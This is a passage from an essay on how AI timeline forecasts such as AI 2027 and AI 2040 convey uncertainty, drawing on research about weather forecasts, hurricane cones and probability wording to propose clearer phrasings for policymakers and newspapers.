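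Readers may even trust a single date less than a range. The review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes work by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc in which people trusted weather forecasts and climate projections less when they gave a single value instead of a range. But it also describes an older experiment in which people chose a precise estimate both when asked which statement they believed more and when asked which made them more sceptical. So readers' apparent trust in a precise date can depend on how a researcher asks about it.

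A range is also reliable only if the forecaster can match its width to the stated confidence. The review reports that software developers who estimated how long their work would take gave equally wide ranges whether the researchers asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence. A reader who sees "90% range" beside a date for AGI can't assume that the forecaster did this any better than the developers.

### Salt on the road

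The best evidence that numbers improve decisions comes from a game about icy roads. *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016), a dissertation supervised by Joslyn, describes and extends the game. Players see a forecast for each night and decide whether to spend part of a budget on salting the roads. If they don't salt and the temperature falls below freezing, they pay a large penalty.

Suppose salt costs $1,000 and the penalty is $6,000. Salting then pays whenever the chance of freezing is above about 17% (1,000/6,000). A player who sees only a forecast low of 1°C can't tell whether the chance is above or below 17%. Most mistakes in the real game came from players who didn't salt when they should have.

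Players who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than players who saw only a temperature, and trusted the forecast more. The advantage grew as the forecasts became less accurate. Telling players whether to salt the roads did not help unless they also saw the probability. Grounds ran three more experiments and found that people with higher numeracy made better use of the probabilities, but that no group did substantially worse with them.

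AI policy resembles the game in that officials need a probability to know when to act. If a government could greatly reduce a disaster's harm at modest cost, it should act well before the disaster becomes likely. Probabilities might be even more useful for AI, because forecasts about it are much less accurate than forecasts of tonight's temperature. But players made the same decision many times, each with a clear cost, and nobody can practise that way on the arrival of AGI.

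The game also has a right answer, unlike most policy decisions, including the hostage raid that Friedman and colleagues put to officials.

### The widening cone

Pictures of uncertainty can also mislead. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone to show where the centre of a storm may go over the next few days. The cone widens because forecasts become less accurate further ahead. About two-thirds of recent forecast errors would fit inside it, so storms can leave the cone fairly often without the forecasts being bad. The cone also doesn't show how large the storm will be.

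In 2017 Lace Padilla and two colleagues compared displays like the cone with maps of many possible storm tracks. Some people thought the widening shape meant the storm was growing. With separate tracks, people had a better sense of where the storm was more and less likely to go, but they gave too much weight to any single track that crossed the place they were asked about.

Anyone who draws a fan of possible dates for AGI should therefore label what its width means. A dated scenario is like a single track from such a map, shown alone, and readers could easily make the same mistake about the year it gives.

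### Formats that AI authors use

Nobody seems to have tested any of the main AI forecast formats in full on readers, though some share features with the formats in the experiments above.

| Format | Example | Tested on readers? |
|---|---|---|
| Year in the title | *AI 2027* | No |
| Dated story with odds in footnotes | *AI 2027* | Only in part, with one-page reports |
| Branching endings | *AI 2027* | No |
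| Several stories with different dates | Shell's "phantom" scenarios | Only in part, with experts' projections |
| Interactive probability distribution | The AI Futures Project's online model | No |
| Regular updates | The AI Futures Project's blog | No |
| Conditional forecasts and triggers | Recommended in the RAND review | No |

The evidence is clearest about footnotes, which make readers leave the story to find the odds. Participants in the Illinois experiment similarly had to click a button to see the table of odds, and the table helped very little. In Dieckmann's studies, participants often relied on the narrative even when they saw the odds on the same page. An author who keeps the story should at least repeat the probability beside the date.

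The only evidence on putting a year in the title comes from the experience with *AI 2027* and an experiment by Menon and Zhang, in which changing the year in a short text had little effect on people's policy views. Menon and Zhang did not ask what probability readers thought the experts had in mind, so their result doesn't show that a year in a title is harmless.

*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, branches more than *AI 2027*. It has five scenarios with two paths each, so ten endings in all. The scenarios differ in whether AI speeds up its own development or levels off, and in whether one developer dominates. Readers therefore see different speeds of progress, which the two endings of *AI 2027* don't show. But a reader who counts the ten endings may wrongly think they are equally likely.

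Readers may also shrink the range they are given. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* reports an experiment in which people read several experts' climate projections and estimated the lowest and highest plausible values. Their ranges were narrower than the experts' combined range, typically by about a third when the experts disagreed and each also gave a range. If readers treated stories about AI the same way, a set of stories that date an event between 2027 and 2045 would leave them with a range of about 12 years instead of 18. An author could reduce the problem by stating the full range and the chance that the event falls outside it.

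### A recommendation with a year in its title

AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, released another long scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. The group explained in its announcement that it called the scenario Plan A because it is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The year in the title therefore means something different from the 2027 in *AI 2027*, which was the authors' most likely year. Readers who take 2040 as a forecast will think the authors expect superintelligence ten years later than it would arrive in the story if the governments didn't intervene. This mistake is more dangerous than expecting superintelligence too early, because it suggests that there is plenty of time.

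Sympathetic writers have mostly kept to the label. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) called the scenario "a wish list", and Rodriguez and Cox (2026) called it a proposal when introducing an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The opening post of the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum contrasted it with "a straightforward prediction of the future", presumably meaning *AI 2027*. These writers already knew the team's work, so their descriptions are poor evidence of how a hurried newspaper reader would interpret the title.

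*AI 2040* has a better label than *AI 2027*, but the announcement is no clearer about the odds. It describes the plan as "plausible enough to aim for", which could mean 5% or 40%. A government deciding whether to attempt the plan would want to know how likely it is to work and what would probably happen if it failed.

### A model that readers can change

The team's online model plots a probability distribution for each forecaster and lets visitors change the assumptions. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published a much simpler calculator that shows why this can be useful. It uses three numbers: how much AI speeds up coding now, how quickly that gain doubles, and how large the speed-up must be for an AI to count as an automated coder.

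Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2 times, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 times at the milestone. In the model, the doubling applies to the gain over working without AI, which is the speed-up minus one. That gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, so the milestone arrives in May 2028. With a doubling time of eight months, it would arrive about 13 months later.

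A reader who tries this learns that the date depends on a doubling time nobody knows well, which is hard to learn from a story. But someone could easily quote the calculator's projected date as Kokotajlo's forecast. The median of his full forecast at the time was November 2027, half a year earlier than the calculator's date, because it also drew on other methods. Newspapers had already made a similar mistake with the 2034 date from the earlier version of the model.

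The August forecasts were also conditional on AI development going "as fast as is technically feasible". Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave the milestone a 10% chance by January 2027, 50% by January 2029 and 90% by January 2050. These dates don't allow for a treaty or any other deliberate slowdown, so Halstead's unconditional dates would be at least as late and probably later. Someone who copies the graph without the text beside it leaves out that condition.

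Regular updates let readers compare each forecaster's new median with the old one, but they also give journalists more chances to report a "delay", and they don't reach people who read the original story once and never return. The team could help by putting the latest figures at the top of the scenario, beside the old figures for the same event.

### What RAND recommends

Sarma and colleagues suggest several changes to forecasts, including making them conditional, so that they show how the predicted dates would move under different policies or levels of investment. They argue that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because officials can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether anything they do would change it. *AI 2040* contains a conditional forecast in story form, in which superintelligence comes in 2030 without government action and in 2040 with it.

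Their review also distinguishes between when an AI system first has a capability, when that capability is widely used, and when it affects society. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. In 2024 exercises, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

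They also want governments to decide in advance what evidence would make them revise their plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. An official with a trigger like this has less need to settle on a year. These proposals are sensible, but they come from a literature review that did not test whether officials understand conditional forecasts better or make better decisions with them.

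### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose a scenario contains the sentence "In March 2027 AI automates coding", and its author gives a 15% chance that this happens by the end of March 2027, a 35% chance that it happens between then and the end of 2028, and a 50% chance that it happens later or never. These invented probabilities assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

For a policymaker, the author could write:

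> If nobody deliberately slows AI development, there is about a 15% chance (10–20%) that by the end of March 2027 a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. There is a 35% chance this happens between April 2027 and the end of 2028, and a 50% chance it happens later or never. If governments agreed on a slowdown, the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 would fall from 50% to about 20%.

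The vague phrase "automates coding" has been replaced with an event an outsider could check. Budescu and colleagues recommended defining events precisely because readers can disagree about the event as well as its probability. In their experiment, people gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about a vaguely defined event than in one about a precise event, although other differences between the sentences may have contributed.

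The forecast gives 15% without adding "unlikely", because the word added nothing to the range in the NATO experiment and might suggest that the official can ignore the risk. The range in brackets may weaken the influence of the surrounding story, as it did in the study by Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic. The forecast includes a single figure because an official who has to compare costs, like a player deciding whether to buy salt, needs one.

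The later dates have their own percentages so that the official doesn't have to guess how far the forecast extends and is less likely to shrink it. Mastrandrea and colleagues also advised authors to consider giving the chances of both outcomes, because people react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving. The last sentence follows Sarma and colleagues' advice to link forecasts to choices, and has the least evidence behind it.

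A newspaper reader needs something shorter:

> Unless someone slows AI development, there is about a 15% chance that AI will be able to replace the programmers at a leading AI company by the end of March 2027, and an 85% chance that this will take longer or never happen.

This version is a single sentence because people will repeat it. In a conference poster, Salmen (2021) reported that people retold low probabilities less accurately than high ones. Low figures drifted towards the middle, while high figures showed no significant drift. The 85% may therefore be repeated more accurately than the 15%, and anyone who remembers one figure can work out the other.

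The newspaper version leaves out the 10–20% range because two ranges and two percentages are a lot to fit in one sentence, and a headline writer would probably keep only one number. The experiments on trust suggest that including the range would do little harm. The newspaper version also avoids "unlikely" because such words work partly as advice, as Collins and Mandel found in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (2019).

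The condition comes at the start, where an editor is less likely to cut it. Dropping it would barely change the March 2027 figure, because a slowdown would hardly have time to take effect, but it matters more for later dates. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, the overall chance by the end of 2028 is 41% (0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%), so a reporter who drops the condition from the policymaker's version and quotes 50% will overstate the chance by nine percentage points.
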